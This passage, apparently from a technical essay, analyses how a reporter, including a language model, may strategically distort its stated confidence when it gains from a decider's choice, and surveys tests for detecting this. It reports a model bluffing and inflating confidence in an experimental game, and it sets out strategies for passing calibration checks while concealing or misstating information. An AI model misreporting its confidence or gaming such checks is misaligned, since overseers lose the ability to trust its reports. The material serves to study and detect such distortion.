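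When a system chooses among several experts, an error in estimating one expert's accuracy can distort its estimates for the others. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) describes a method that learns a number for each expert, then estimates each expert's accuracy by dividing their number by 1 minus the sum of all the experts' numbers. If two experts are right 70% and 60% of the time, the correct numbers are 0.304 and 0.261. Suppose the system sets the weaker expert's number 0.05 too high. That expert's estimated accuracy rises from 60% to 81%, while the stronger expert's rises from 70% to 79%, so the system now prefers the weaker expert. The paper also proposes a version that estimates each expert's accuracy separately, which keeps the error from spreading but had other drawbacks in practice.

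### When the fallback has incentives too

The fallback may have a stake in the deferral decision, which these systems don't account for when they treat its performance as a fact to be measured. For example, a specialist paid by the case gains from attracting cases, and an overworked reviewer gains from avoiding them.

Suppose the fallback in the running example is a reviewer who is right 40% of the time. If she claims 60%, a decider that believes her raises its threshold to 0.6. It then defers cases where the reporter's confidence is between 0.4 and 0.6, which it should have accepted, and loses 0.02. If she claims 20%, the decider wrongly accepts cases between 0.2 and 0.4 and loses the same amount. If she and the reporter both add 0.2, their exaggerations cancel and the decider makes the right choices.

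Learned deferral offers some protection because it relies on experts' answers rather than what they say about themselves. But an expert who knows that the system is learning from her can still influence it. She could take extra care during the training period to get more cases later, or answer carelessly to get fewer.

A human fallback may also misjudge her own accuracy if she uses AI. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked unaided. People became overconfident when they had help with the judgement, and underconfident when they had help with both memory and judgement.

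The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which accuracy fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it. The share of people willing to admit they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%, and paying them raised it only to 8%. A reviewer who consults a similar model may therefore repeat its mistake confidently, which defeats the purpose of deferring to her.

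### How people respond to an AI's stated confidence

People advised by an AI don't usually apply a formula to its confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how 184 participants used an AI's confidence on 20 logic puzzles. Participants first chose one of five answers on their own, then saw a suggested answer with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer.

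The researchers had scripted the suggestions, which were right on ten of the twenty puzzles. On eight puzzles, confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven this was reversed, and on the remaining five confidence was medium. Accuracy improved by 20 percentage points when confidence matched correctness and by only 2 points when it was reversed, a gain that could have been due to chance.

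The next table shows how people went wrong. Good use of advice includes following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The other two rows are odds ratios that compare a mistake with the corresponding good choice, so a value above 1 means that the mistake was more common:

| | Matched | Reversed | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good use of the advice | 47% | 25% | 43% |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
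| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 | 1.44 |

Confident wrong advice misled some people, but most of those who had started with the right answer kept it. Low confidence in right advice did more damage, because people who had started with a wrong answer usually ignored the correction. The puzzles' difficulty may partly explain this. In an earlier pilot study, people solved only about 26% of them alone, so they had few right answers to give up. On tasks that people usually get right, overconfident advice might do more damage than underconfident advice.

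Medium confidence did far less harm than reversed confidence, even though it revealed little about whether the advice was right. People who take stated confidence at face value are safer when it is vague than when it is misleading.

The experiment compares two extremes. Fregosi and colleagues call the matched advice calibrated, but highly confident advice in that condition was always right, which is more than calibration requires. The result shows how much people can lose when advice is more confident where it is wrong, but it doesn't show the effect of a 10-point exaggeration. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

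Participants also rated the advice's usefulness from 1 to 4. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, while advice with matched confidence averaged 2.21 and advice with reversed confidence 2.09. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward it much more for expressing high confidence than for matching its confidence to its accuracy.

Fregosi and colleagues contrast their results with a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes made its users more accurate. This can happen when users discount the stated number. If they treat 80% as 70%, a model with 80% confidence can offset this by reporting 90%. But 90% would mislead users who take it at face value, so a model that gives everyone the same number will mislead at least one group.

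## Comparing reports with outcomes to find a distortion

A decider who knows how a reporter distorts its confidence can often correct for the distortion. But the reporter has no reason to explain it, so the decider has to infer it from the reports and their outcomes.

Suppose acceptance is again worth 0.09 to the reporter in the running example. The reporter then states exactly 40% whenever its actual belief is from 10% to 40%. These reports make up 30% of all cases and come true only 25% of the time.

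### The plain calibration test

The simplest check is a reliability table, but chance alone will produce some gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on such chance errors, puts the probability that the observed share misses the true one by ε or more at no higher than 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of outcomes. Setting this to 5% gives

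n = ln 40 / (2ε²) ≈ 1.84 / ε².

| Half-width of the 95% interval | Outcomes needed at that report | Cases needed if 30% of reports are at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 82 | 270 |
| 5 points | about 740 | 2,500 |
| 1 point | about 18,400 | 61,000 |

The gap in the running example is 15 points, so 82 outcomes for reports of 40% are barely enough to detect it. The interval excludes 40% only if the observed share is 25% or less, which happens about half the time. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for any true frequency. With the same 82 outcomes, an exact binomial test of the 40% claim would detect the distortion about 78% of the time. A decider who checks ten levels at once needs about 133 outcomes per level, instead of 82, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

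*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* points out that for any test, the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the inflation. Small distortions are therefore almost impossible to find, though they also do little harm. If acceptance were worth only 0.0001, reporters would inflate by at most one point, and reports of 40% would come true 39.5% of the time. Measuring that half-point gap would take about 74,000 outcomes for reports of 40%, and since only 1% of reports would be at 40%, it would take 7.4 million cases to collect them. The decider would lose 0.00005 per case.

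The calculation also assumes that outcomes are independent. A hundred forecasts about one election contain much less information than a hundred forecasts about different events.

Even with unlimited data, the test can't tell strategy from honest error.

### Removing or reversing the stake

To check whether a stake distorts stated confidence, the decider can ask the same questions with and without the stake. If the reporter would remember its first answer, the decider can instead use similar questions and randomly choose which ones carry the stake. The decider then compares average stated confidence and accuracy between the two conditions. If confidence is higher with the stake but accuracy is the same, this suggests that the stake inflated the reports.

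In the running example, reports average 50% without a stake. A reward for acceptance raises 30% of the reports by 15 points on average, which brings the overall average to 54.5%. An equal reward for deferral lowers the overall average from 50% to 45.5%. Accuracy is 50% in all three cases. Comparing the two rewards with each other, rather than comparing one with no stake, doubles the difference from 4.5 to 9 points. It also cancels anything that shifts reports the same way under both rewards, such as a general tendency to sound surer when money comes up. The experiments by Charness and colleagues on people entering a contest had this advantage.

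The comparison needs less data than a calibration test because the shift in reports is visible before anyone knows the outcomes. Suppose the difference between a reporter's two answers to the same question has a standard deviation of 20 points. About 170 questions would be enough to measure the average shift to within 3 points. Measuring calibration that precisely at one level of confidence takes about 2,050 outcomes. The decider still needs outcomes to check that accuracy hasn't changed. If answers to one question in ten switch between right and wrong, measuring the change in accuracy to within 3 points takes about 430 questions.

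A stake often changes accuracy, because it can make a reporter try harder or distract it. Arghal and colleagues found that a language model was less accurate inside their game than outside it. To test whether the prompt's length was responsible, they padded the plain prompt with neutral text. Accuracy didn't fall, but the padding also restated the answer format, so the result didn't settle the question. They also nearly misgraded the answers. In the game, 16.6% of the model's answers were something other than a bare option letter, often the option's value, compared with 0.5% outside it. A program that read only the first letter would have marked all of these wrong.

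Prompt wording is another confound. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence varies with how a prompt frames the request, yet most benchmarks use only one wording. A careful experimenter would write several versions of each prompt and add a control that mentions a fee the reporter earns regardless of the confidence it states.

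Asking an extra question can change the behaviour under study. Arghal and colleagues found that asking the model to estimate how the user would respond lowered its rate of bluffing on hard tasks by 21 percentage points, while only describing the user's aims changed the rate by less than one point.

Selecting cases by their first report can make a distortion look larger than it is. Arghal and colleagues called a mathematics question hard if the model stated less than 60% confidence when asked plainly. In the game, the model stated 60% or more on 65% of these questions. Part of that rise may be noise, because a question that got an unusually low number the first time tends to get a higher one the next time, with or without a stake. Asking the plain question twice would measure this effect.

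Finding no shift is weaker evidence than finding one, because a reporter that recognizes the test can give the same number both times. The comparison also can't detect inflation that training has made habitual, since the model then inflates in both versions. Detecting this habit requires varying the reward during training, as Damani and colleagues did.

### Reports that bunch at the threshold

A distortion can also show up in the reports alone. If the reporter in the running example were honest, about 10 of every 1,000 reports would fall on each whole percentage. With the stake, 300 fall on exactly 40%, and none fall between 10% and 40%. Even ten reports can reveal the distortion, because an honest reporter would put three or more of them on 40% only about one time in 9,000.

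That calculation requires knowing how honest reports would be distributed. A decider who doesn't know this can compare the number of reports just above the threshold with the number just below, because there is no obvious reason for the distribution of honest beliefs to jump at a number the decider chose.

Economists use the same idea to check studies that compare people on either side of a cutoff, such as students who narrowly won or missed a scholarship. These studies can go wrong if people can choose their side. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) gives the example of a teacher who grades with the pass mark in mind. The teacher has a reason to raise a score just below the mark but no reason to change one just above it, so the number of scores jumps at the mark.

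The standard test comes from McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*. It starts with a histogram whose bars are very narrow and never straddle the cutoff. It then smooths the bars on each side separately, giving most weight to those nearest the cutoff, and estimates the height of the curve at the cutoff from the right (f₊) and from the left (f₋). The test statistic is

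ln f₊ − ln f₋,

which should be near zero if nobody manipulates the score. With n observations and a smoothing window of width h, its standard error is approximately

√[ (4.8 / nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) ].

In McCrary's simulations with 1,000 observations, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so 4% to 7% of the time. He also found no jump at zero in the Democratic margin in US House elections, where voters can hardly coordinate, but strong evidence of manipulation in House votes on bills, where members can make deals.

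With 1,000 evenly spread reports and a window of 10 points, the standard error is 0.31, so the test detects a jump only if reports are at least about 1.8 times as dense above the threshold as below it. With 10,000 reports, a ratio of about 1.2 is enough. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) proposes a version that doesn't use a histogram. According to the paper, the histogram can greatly reduce the original test's power.

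McCrary's formula doesn't work for the running example, because there are no reports just below 40% and the logarithm of zero is undefined. A simpler test, which *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) recommends as a complement, is to count the reports on each side of the threshold. If honest reports within 5 points of the threshold are equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that all six of six reports fall on the same side is about 3%. The distorted reporter would give six reports in that range in about 17 cases.

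Rounding is a bigger problem with stated confidence. A person who honestly rounds to the nearest 10% will often say "40%", even with nothing at stake. In Arghal and colleagues' comparison, 94% of the model's reports in the game were multiples of 10%, compared with 10% when they asked it plainly. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) notes that the usual assumption of a continuous score is often hard to defend, and economists have developed versions of the test for discrete scores.

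A decider can often avoid confusing honest rounding with strategic reporting by setting the threshold at a number that isn't round, such as 43%, where few honest reports should cluster. It can also move the threshold and check whether the cluster of reports moves too, which would happen with strategic reporting but not with honest rounding.

The gap in the reports between 10% and 40% also shows how much the reporter values acceptance. Economists call a cutoff that brings a sudden gain a notch, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews their use of notches to study how people and firms respond to incentives. A reporter at the lower edge of the gap has a true confidence of 10% and is indifferent between stating that and stating 40%, so acceptance must be worth (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 to it. In real data, the edge would be blurred because reporters have different stakes.

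The test can miss manipulation that runs in both directions. McCrary imagines teachers who decide which students attend summer school by adjusting their test scores. They fail some students who would benefit and pass an equal number who would be harmed, so the two groups cancel out and the test finds nothing. The same would happen if half of a decider's reporters wanted acceptance and stated 40%, and the other half wanted to be excused and stated 39%. The histogram would still have an obvious heap around the threshold, but with about equal counts on each side. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) also argues that the test isn't valid without a further assumption, such as manipulation in only one direction.

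A straight-line acceptance rule also leaves little trace, because it raises nearly every report by the same amount.

When reports bunch at one confidence level, outcomes can confirm that they are distorted. In the running example, reports of 41% come true 41% of the time, but reports of 40% come true only 25% of the time. Honest overconfidence would normally change gradually from one level to the next, so a sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the decider's threshold is much stronger evidence of strategic reporting than a calibration gap elsewhere.

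### A fall in discrimination

Bunching makes reports less informative, so a decider might also watch for a fall in discrimination. This worked in Arghal and colleagues' game, where the model's confidence levels for right and wrong answers became much more similar.

Checking the AUROC would hardly work in the running example. The AUROC is 0.833 with honest reports and falls only to 0.824 when 30% of reports are bunched at 40%, although the decider loses a quarter of its gain from the reports. The fall is small because bunching erases only the order within the bunch, and few pairs of right and wrong answers fall entirely within it. With 1,000 outcomes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.012, so a decider couldn't distinguish this fall from chance.

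A large fall in discrimination suggests that many reports have collapsed into a few values, but it can also happen without distortion, such as when the reporter can't tell what it knows on a new set of questions. A strictly increasing distortion, however large, doesn't change discrimination.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All the checks that rely on outcomes can miss under-reported confidence if the decider never tries the deferred cases. Under-reporting leads the decider to defer more cases, and no one learns how often those cases would have succeeded. Inflation can still be detected, because the decider accepts the inflated cases and some of them fail.

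For example, the reporter who wants to be excused states 39% whenever it believes anything from 40% to 70%, so the decider defers all of these cases. The cases it accepts have honest reports of 70% or more, and those answers are correct exactly as often as stated. The reliability table for accepted cases is therefore perfect, although the decider is turning down good answers.

A random audit solves this. After receiving each report below the threshold, the decider tries the case anyway with a probability of, say, 10%. For 4,000 cases, the expected results are:

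| Group | Cases | Tried | Right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, stated 70% or more | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,020 | 1 |
| Deferred, stated 39% as an excuse | 1,200 | 120 | 66 | 10 |
| Deferred, honest low reports | 1,600 | 160 | 32 | 10 |

In the audit, answers given with a stated confidence of 39% are right 55% of the time. With 120 outcomes, Hoeffding's interval runs from about 43% to 67%, which excludes 39%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

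The weights matter when the decider combines the groups. Of the 1,480 cases it tried, 1,118 were right, or 76%. That figure is far too high for the reporter's overall accuracy, because accepted cases were ten times as likely to be tried. Each audited case stands for ten deferred ones, so the correct estimate is

(1,020 + 10 × 66 + 10 × 32) / 4,000 = 50%.

Chen and colleagues used the same weighting to pay experts fairly for forecasts about options the decider seldom chose. Here it keeps the accepted cases from dominating the record.

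Auditing means knowingly accepting some bad cases. If the reporter is honest, a 10% audit loses 0.008 per case. The decider can reduce this loss by auditing more heavily where it suspects under-reporting. It might audit 20% of cases with reports between 30% and 40%, giving each a weight of 5, and 2% of cases with lower reports, giving each a weight of 50. The larger weights make the overall estimate noisier, since a single lucky answer counts as fifty.

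The decider can sometimes audit a report without acting on the answer. If a language model answers a question before the system passes it to a human reviewer, the decider can compare the two answers afterwards. This takes little extra work, but it treats the reviewer's answer as correct, and reviewers make mistakes. In either kind of audit, the decider must choose the cases at random after receiving the reports, because a reporter who knew in advance which cases would be audited could report honestly only on those.

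### Checking as the results come in

A decider who monitors a reporter usually tests the record repeatedly, but an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if it is run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. A decider who tests after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result will wrongly accuse a calibrated reporter about 19% of the time.

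Waiting until the end to check calibration has a drawback too, because opposite biases can cancel out. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster who plans to check a new model after a year. If the model is biased one way in the first half and the other way in the second, the full year's results may look fine.

Their solution uses e-values, which work like the winnings from a fair bet. The decider starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the reporter is calibrated. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The decider can therefore check the total after every outcome and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

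For the running example, suppose the decider suspects that reports of 40% really come true 25% of the time. After each such report, it multiplies its money by 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 if the answer is right and by 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 if it is wrong. If the reports are calibrated, the average multiplier is

0.4 × 0.625 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the suspicion is correct, the money reaches 20 after a little over 60 outcomes on average, or about 200 cases. Continuous checking needn't require more data than a single test.

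The bet works less well if the suspicion is wrong. For example, if reports of 40% come true 35% of the time, this bet tends to lose money and will usually miss the problem. A decider who also suspects under-reporting can put half its money on a true frequency of 25% and half on 55%. For the total to grow 20-fold, the first half alone must then grow 40-fold, which takes about 14 more outcomes than if all the money were on 25%. Arnold and colleagues note that making a valid test is easy, but choosing bets that detect real miscalibration is harder.

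The running total also helps show when a problem occurred. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) explains that a rising e-value marks a period of miscalibration, while a falling one means either that the forecasts are calibrated or that the kind of error has changed. The e-value doesn't identify the kind of error, so the decider still needs a reliability table for the period when it rose.

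The method is weaker when outcomes arrive late. Simply multiplying the bets is not valid if a reporter makes new forecasts before earlier ones resolve, according to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026). One of the corrections it describes restores validity but severely reduces the test's power. A decider who learns a year later whether an adviser was right may therefore wait much longer for firm evidence.

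### Comparing a model's stated confidence with other signals

A decider can also estimate a language model's confidence from evidence other than the number it states. One method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. The version in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* uses a second model to compare each sentence of a response with other sampled responses. A sample scores 0 if it supports the sentence, 1 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither. Confidence is 1 minus the average score, so if seven of ten samples support a sentence, two are neutral and one contradicts it, the average is 0.2 and the confidence is 80%.

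Repeated sampling works with any model that answers questions, but *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. The method also measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that has learned a false date may repeat it in every sample.

Another signal is the probability that the model assigned to each word or word fragment of its answer as it wrote it. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages these probabilities, which requires no extra computation by the model. Getting the models to state their confidence was harder. In a pilot with five questions, one of the two models gave a readable confidence only once, even with the best of three prompts.

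Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe had a calibration error of 4.4 points on 3,020 forecasts, compared with 9.3 points for the model's stated confidence. The stated confidence was too high whenever it was above 50%. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from two news sources outside its training data. On one of those sources, the stated confidence hardly distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.587.

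*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites a 2024 comparison in which probes generalized poorly to new data. Probes also need the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models don't usually share with customers.

A gap between the probe and the stated number can have causes other than dishonesty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It attributes this to a failure to convert internal information into words, which can happen even when no reward depends on the number. A probe also learns from outcomes which internal patterns accompany right answers, and the model may be unable to use those patterns when it states a number.

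The decider can learn more from these signals by comparing them under different stakes. If a fee for acceptance raises the stated confidence while the probe's reading and the agreement between samples stay the same, the fee has probably changed the report and not the belief. If all three move together, the prompt may have changed how the model approaches the question. The decider would first need to check that the probe is accurate under both prompts, because a probe trained only on plain questions could give misleading readings when the prompt mentions a fee.

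## How a reporter can pass a calibration test without being honest

A reporter that knows how the decider will check it can tailor its reports to the check. A calibration test is easy to pass this way because it compares groups of reports with their average outcomes and doesn't reveal what the reporter knew about each case.

### Calibrated concealment

In the running example, a reporter that always states the average, 50%, is perfectly calibrated but gives the decider no way to tell better answers from worse ones. The decider accepts every answer, so the reporter couldn't get more accepted by lying differently. The decider earns 0.10 instead of the 0.18 it would earn with honest reports.

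A reporter that fails the test can be more useful to the decider than the perfectly calibrated one. The reporter that raises beliefs between 10% and 40% to reach the threshold would eventually fail, but it leaves the decider with 0.135 per case, which is 0.035 more than the perfectly calibrated reporter does.

Stating the average no longer wins acceptance if the threshold is higher than the average. Suppose deferral is worth 0.6. With honest reports, the decider accepts 40% of cases and gains 0.08 over always deferring. But the reporter can instead say 60% whenever it believes more than 20%. Beliefs between 20% and 100% average 60%, so these reports are calibrated too. The decider then accepts 80% of cases and gains nothing over always deferring.

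Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how far a forecaster can take this. In their model, a decider checks the forecaster's record before every new forecast. If the record is calibrated, within a tolerance that shrinks over time, he takes the forecast at face value. Otherwise he ignores it, at a heavy cost to the forecaster. In their example, the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 80%, so an honest forecaster says 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten days, three ways of forecasting did as follows:

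| Forecasts | Rain on the five days with the higher forecast | Rain on the other five days | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (honest) | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 60% and 40% | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 100% and 0% | 4 | 1 | No |

The forecaster produces the middle row in the long run by hiding some of what she knows. When she believes 80%, she says 60% two times out of three and 40% the third time, and when she believes 20%, she does the reverse. It then rains on two thirds × 80% + one third × 20% = 60% of the days when she says 60%.

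Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a forecaster can pass with any distribution of forecasts she can make by averaging her honest forecasts in this way, and with no others. So a calibration requirement stops her from overstating on average and from claiming more certainty than she has, but it doesn't stop her from withholding information.

She can also withhold some of what she knows. In another of their examples, a financial platform knows whether the probability that the market will rise is 5% or 95%. Vague forecasts keep users on the site longer, while precise ones improve the platform's reputation. If these two benefits are suitably balanced, the platform's best policy is to announce 15% and 85%. It would rather announce 0% and 100%, but those forecasts would fail the test.

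Jain and Perchet show that a decider who follows calibrated reports at face value is still guaranteed to do at least as well in the long run as with the best fixed policy, such as accepting everything. So the payoff in the running example can't fall below 0.10 while the reports are calibrated.

Real tests have to allow for some chance error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study how a self-interested reporter would best use a small allowance of calibration error. When the reporter's payoff depends only on the prediction, the best strategy is to overstate the highest probabilities, understate the lowest and stay calibrated in between.

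With a threshold of 0.6, only overstating confidence helps a reporter that wants acceptance. If the test allows an average error of 2 points, the reporter can say 60% whenever it believes more than about 15%. Those reports come true 57.6% of the time. The decider accepts 85% of cases and ends up 0.02 worse off than if it had always deferred, a loss equal to the allowed error. By the bound used earlier, the decider would need about 3,300 outcomes at that report to detect the gap between 60% and 57.6%.

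### Heavier penalties for miscalibration

Guo and Shmaya (2021) show in *Costly miscalibration* that punishing miscalibration more severely can help the reporter rather than get the decider the full truth.

Guo and Shmaya's reporter is an online platform that recommends products. Redfin, an American property site, calls a house a "hot home" if it has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They followed 2,150 hot homes around Chicago and found that only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. In their model, such a platform incurs a penalty, for instance damage to its reputation, equal to λ times the average gap between what its messages claim and what turns out to be true.

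Suppose a quarter of all products are good. A customer gains 1 by buying a good product and loses 1 by buying a bad one, so without information she buys nothing. The platform knows which products are good but earns 1 from any sale. Its best plan is to recommend all the good products and an equal number of bad ones, and to say truthfully that a recommended product has a 50% chance of being good. That is just enough for the customer to buy.

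The platform would be tempted to recommend more bad products under the same label. Each extra bad product raises its penalty by λ/2 and its expected sales by the probability that the customer buys. If that probability exceeds λ/2, the platform has a reason to cheat. When λ is 1, she buys half of the recommended products, which is a quarter of all products. When λ is 2, she can buy every recommended product, so the platform sells twice as much. She gains nothing on average in either case, because half of what she buys is bad. If the platform told her which products were good, she would gain 0.25 per product.

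The heavier penalty made the platform's claim credible, but the claim was still as vague as the platform wanted. Guo and Shmaya prove that, for this kind of sale and a broad class of ways to measure the gap, the platform's best achievable payoff never falls as the penalty rises. They contrast this with models in which a sender must name the true state, "good" or "bad", and is penalized for naming the wrong one. In those models, the sender can avoid the penalty only by revealing everything. A decider can't apply that rule to stated confidence, because the reporter doesn't know the outcome and the decider doesn't know the reporter's belief.

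When the penalty is low, the platform may have to make bolder claims to be believed. Guo and Shmaya give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who must cancel fewer than 1% of bookings. A customer whose host cancels has good reason to be suspicious if she hears that the same thing recently happened to another customer.

### Calibration without knowledge

The reporters described so far know more than they report. A reporter can also pass a calibration test while knowing nothing, not even the average.

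Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule that Nature can predict, Nature can ruin her record by sending rain whenever she says less than 50% and keeping the day dry otherwise. Every group of forecasts is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who randomizes can bring her forecasts and the observed frequencies as close together as she likes, whatever weather Nature picks.

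One simple method uses only the forecasts 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and treats each as covering a band of 5 points on either side:

1. If the record of some forecast lies inside its band, the forecaster uses that forecast.
2. Otherwise, she looks for two neighbouring forecasts, such as 35% and 45%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because rain can't be too rare for the 5% forecast or too frequent for the 95% one.
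3. She chooses between the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error.

Rain improves the record of the 45% forecast if she picked 45%, and worsens the record of the 35% forecast if she picked 35%. A dry day does the opposite. With the right odds, the expected improvement and the expected damage cancel, and Nature can't prevent this because it settles the weather without seeing her random choice. The accumulated errors then grow far more slowly than the number of days, so the gaps shrink until they fit inside the bands. Narrower bands give a closer match.

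The method requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before she makes the next forecast. An adviser who waits a year for results can't use it, and neither can a language model that answers each question without seeing how its earlier answers turned out. Such a reporter can still pass the test by stating the average success rate every time, if it knows that rate.

A more elaborate test wouldn't necessarily catch an ignorant forecaster. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers any rule that passes or fails a forecaster based on a sequence of forecasts and outcomes. If the rule passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it, whatever the outcomes.

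His proof uses a minimax theorem, which implies that in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it doesn't matter which side has to reveal its randomized plan first. If Nature had to reveal first how it would generate the weather, the forecaster could report the true probabilities and pass. So there must be a randomized way of forecasting that does just as well when the forecaster knows nothing about Nature's plan. Shmaya (2008) later extended the result to essentially every test of a single forecaster who predicts one step at a time.

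### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can't pass

These results assume that the test must never reject an honest expert, whatever her field. A test that requires her to beat the average would break this rule, because an expert who forecasts fair coin tosses can honestly say only 50%. The decider can therefore avoid Sandroni's result by demanding useful forecasts, but honest experts in unpredictable fields will then fail.

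Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, also accept some wrongful rejections. They construct a calibration-based test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, and that fails an informed forecaster only if the true process belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense. But a decider can't be certain that the process it faces lies outside that set.

Another way to prevent this manipulation is to ask the expert for more than the next forecast. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires a complete probabilistic theory in advance, including what it would predict after events that may never happen, which few real advisers could write down. The paper's test is unlikely to reject the true theory, and no method of choosing a theory at random can reliably pass it.

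Comparing several forecasters is more practical. Suppose one reporter says 80% for half of the cases and 20% for the rest, and both figures match how often the answers are right, while an ignorant reporter always says 50%. Each is calibrated when checked separately. But in the cases where the first says 80%, the answers are right 80% of the time, so the second is off by 30 points. Economists have proved that a test of this kind can separate informed from ignorant forecasters even when the ignorant ones know how it works. The test helps less against concealment, because two informed reporters who want acceptance can both say 50%.

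*The principal-agent approach to testing experts* notes that this literature doesn't specify how anyone benefits from finding out whether an expert is informed. For deferral, the benefit is a better choice of which cases to accept. A decider can measure that improvement directly, without determining what the reporter knows.

### Rewards for a lower calibration error

The tests so far are pass or fail. If an employer or a benchmark instead rewards the lowest calibration error, even a reporter with no stake in the decision may have a reason to lie.

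In the running example, if an honest reporter never states the same probability twice and the decider doesn't group its reports, the measured calibration error averages 33 points. If the reporter instead says 50% for all 100 cases, the error averages about 4 points. Grouping reports into bins lowers the honest reporter's measured error but doesn't remove the incentive to give the same report every time. Hartline and colleagues prove that for the calibration measures in use before theirs, replacing every report with the average report never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it.

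A reporter that sees each outcome before making its next report can also lie to offset earlier bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with events that come in blocks of three. The first event is a fair coin toss, the second certainly fails and the third certainly succeeds. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about 4, and that difference counts as calibration error.

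A strategic forecaster can reduce the error to exactly zero. She says 50% for the toss. If it comes up heads, she says 50% again for the second event, which she knows will fail. If it comes up tails, she is honest about the second event but says 50% for the third, which she knows will succeed. Either way, each block adds one success and one failure to the 50% row.

Despite her perfect record, her reports leave the decider worse off than honest ones would. With a threshold of 0.4, honest reports are worth 0.7 more per block than always deferring. Hers are worth only 0.5 more, because in half of the blocks the decider accepts a guaranteed failure.

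The problem isn't confined to such blocks. Haghtalab and colleagues analyse the smooth calibration error, which avoids sharp bins. It gives each report r a weight w(r) between −1 and 1 that can change only gradually as r changes, and chooses the weights that maximize

sum of w(report) × (outcome − report).

For any series of T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's expected error is at least of order √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep hers to a power of log T. For a million events, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of T is about 14, though the theorem does not specify the constants or the exact power.

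These errors are totals over all the events. The honest forecaster's total divided by T still shrinks towards zero as T grows, so she would pass a long test with a sensible tolerance. The lies matter when the decider ranks forecasters or pays them based on small differences in calibration.

Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is to include each event with probability one half and average the smooth calibration error over all possible selections. In the example with blocks, the strategic forecaster's success and failure no longer always cancel, because a selection may include only one of them. Each block leaves her with an unmatched success a quarter of the time, an unmatched failure a quarter of the time and no error otherwise. The honest forecaster has the same chances, so the strategic forecaster gains nothing by lying.

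In general, honesty is only approximately the best strategy under this measure. The honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve, so a forecaster may still gain a little by lying.

### A measure based on decisions

A decider may care less about calibration than about the losses that bad reports cause. U-calibration measures the most that any decider with payoffs in a fixed range would have lost by following the forecasts instead of the best single forecast chosen in hindsight. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, find two faults in this measure that random selection doesn't fix.

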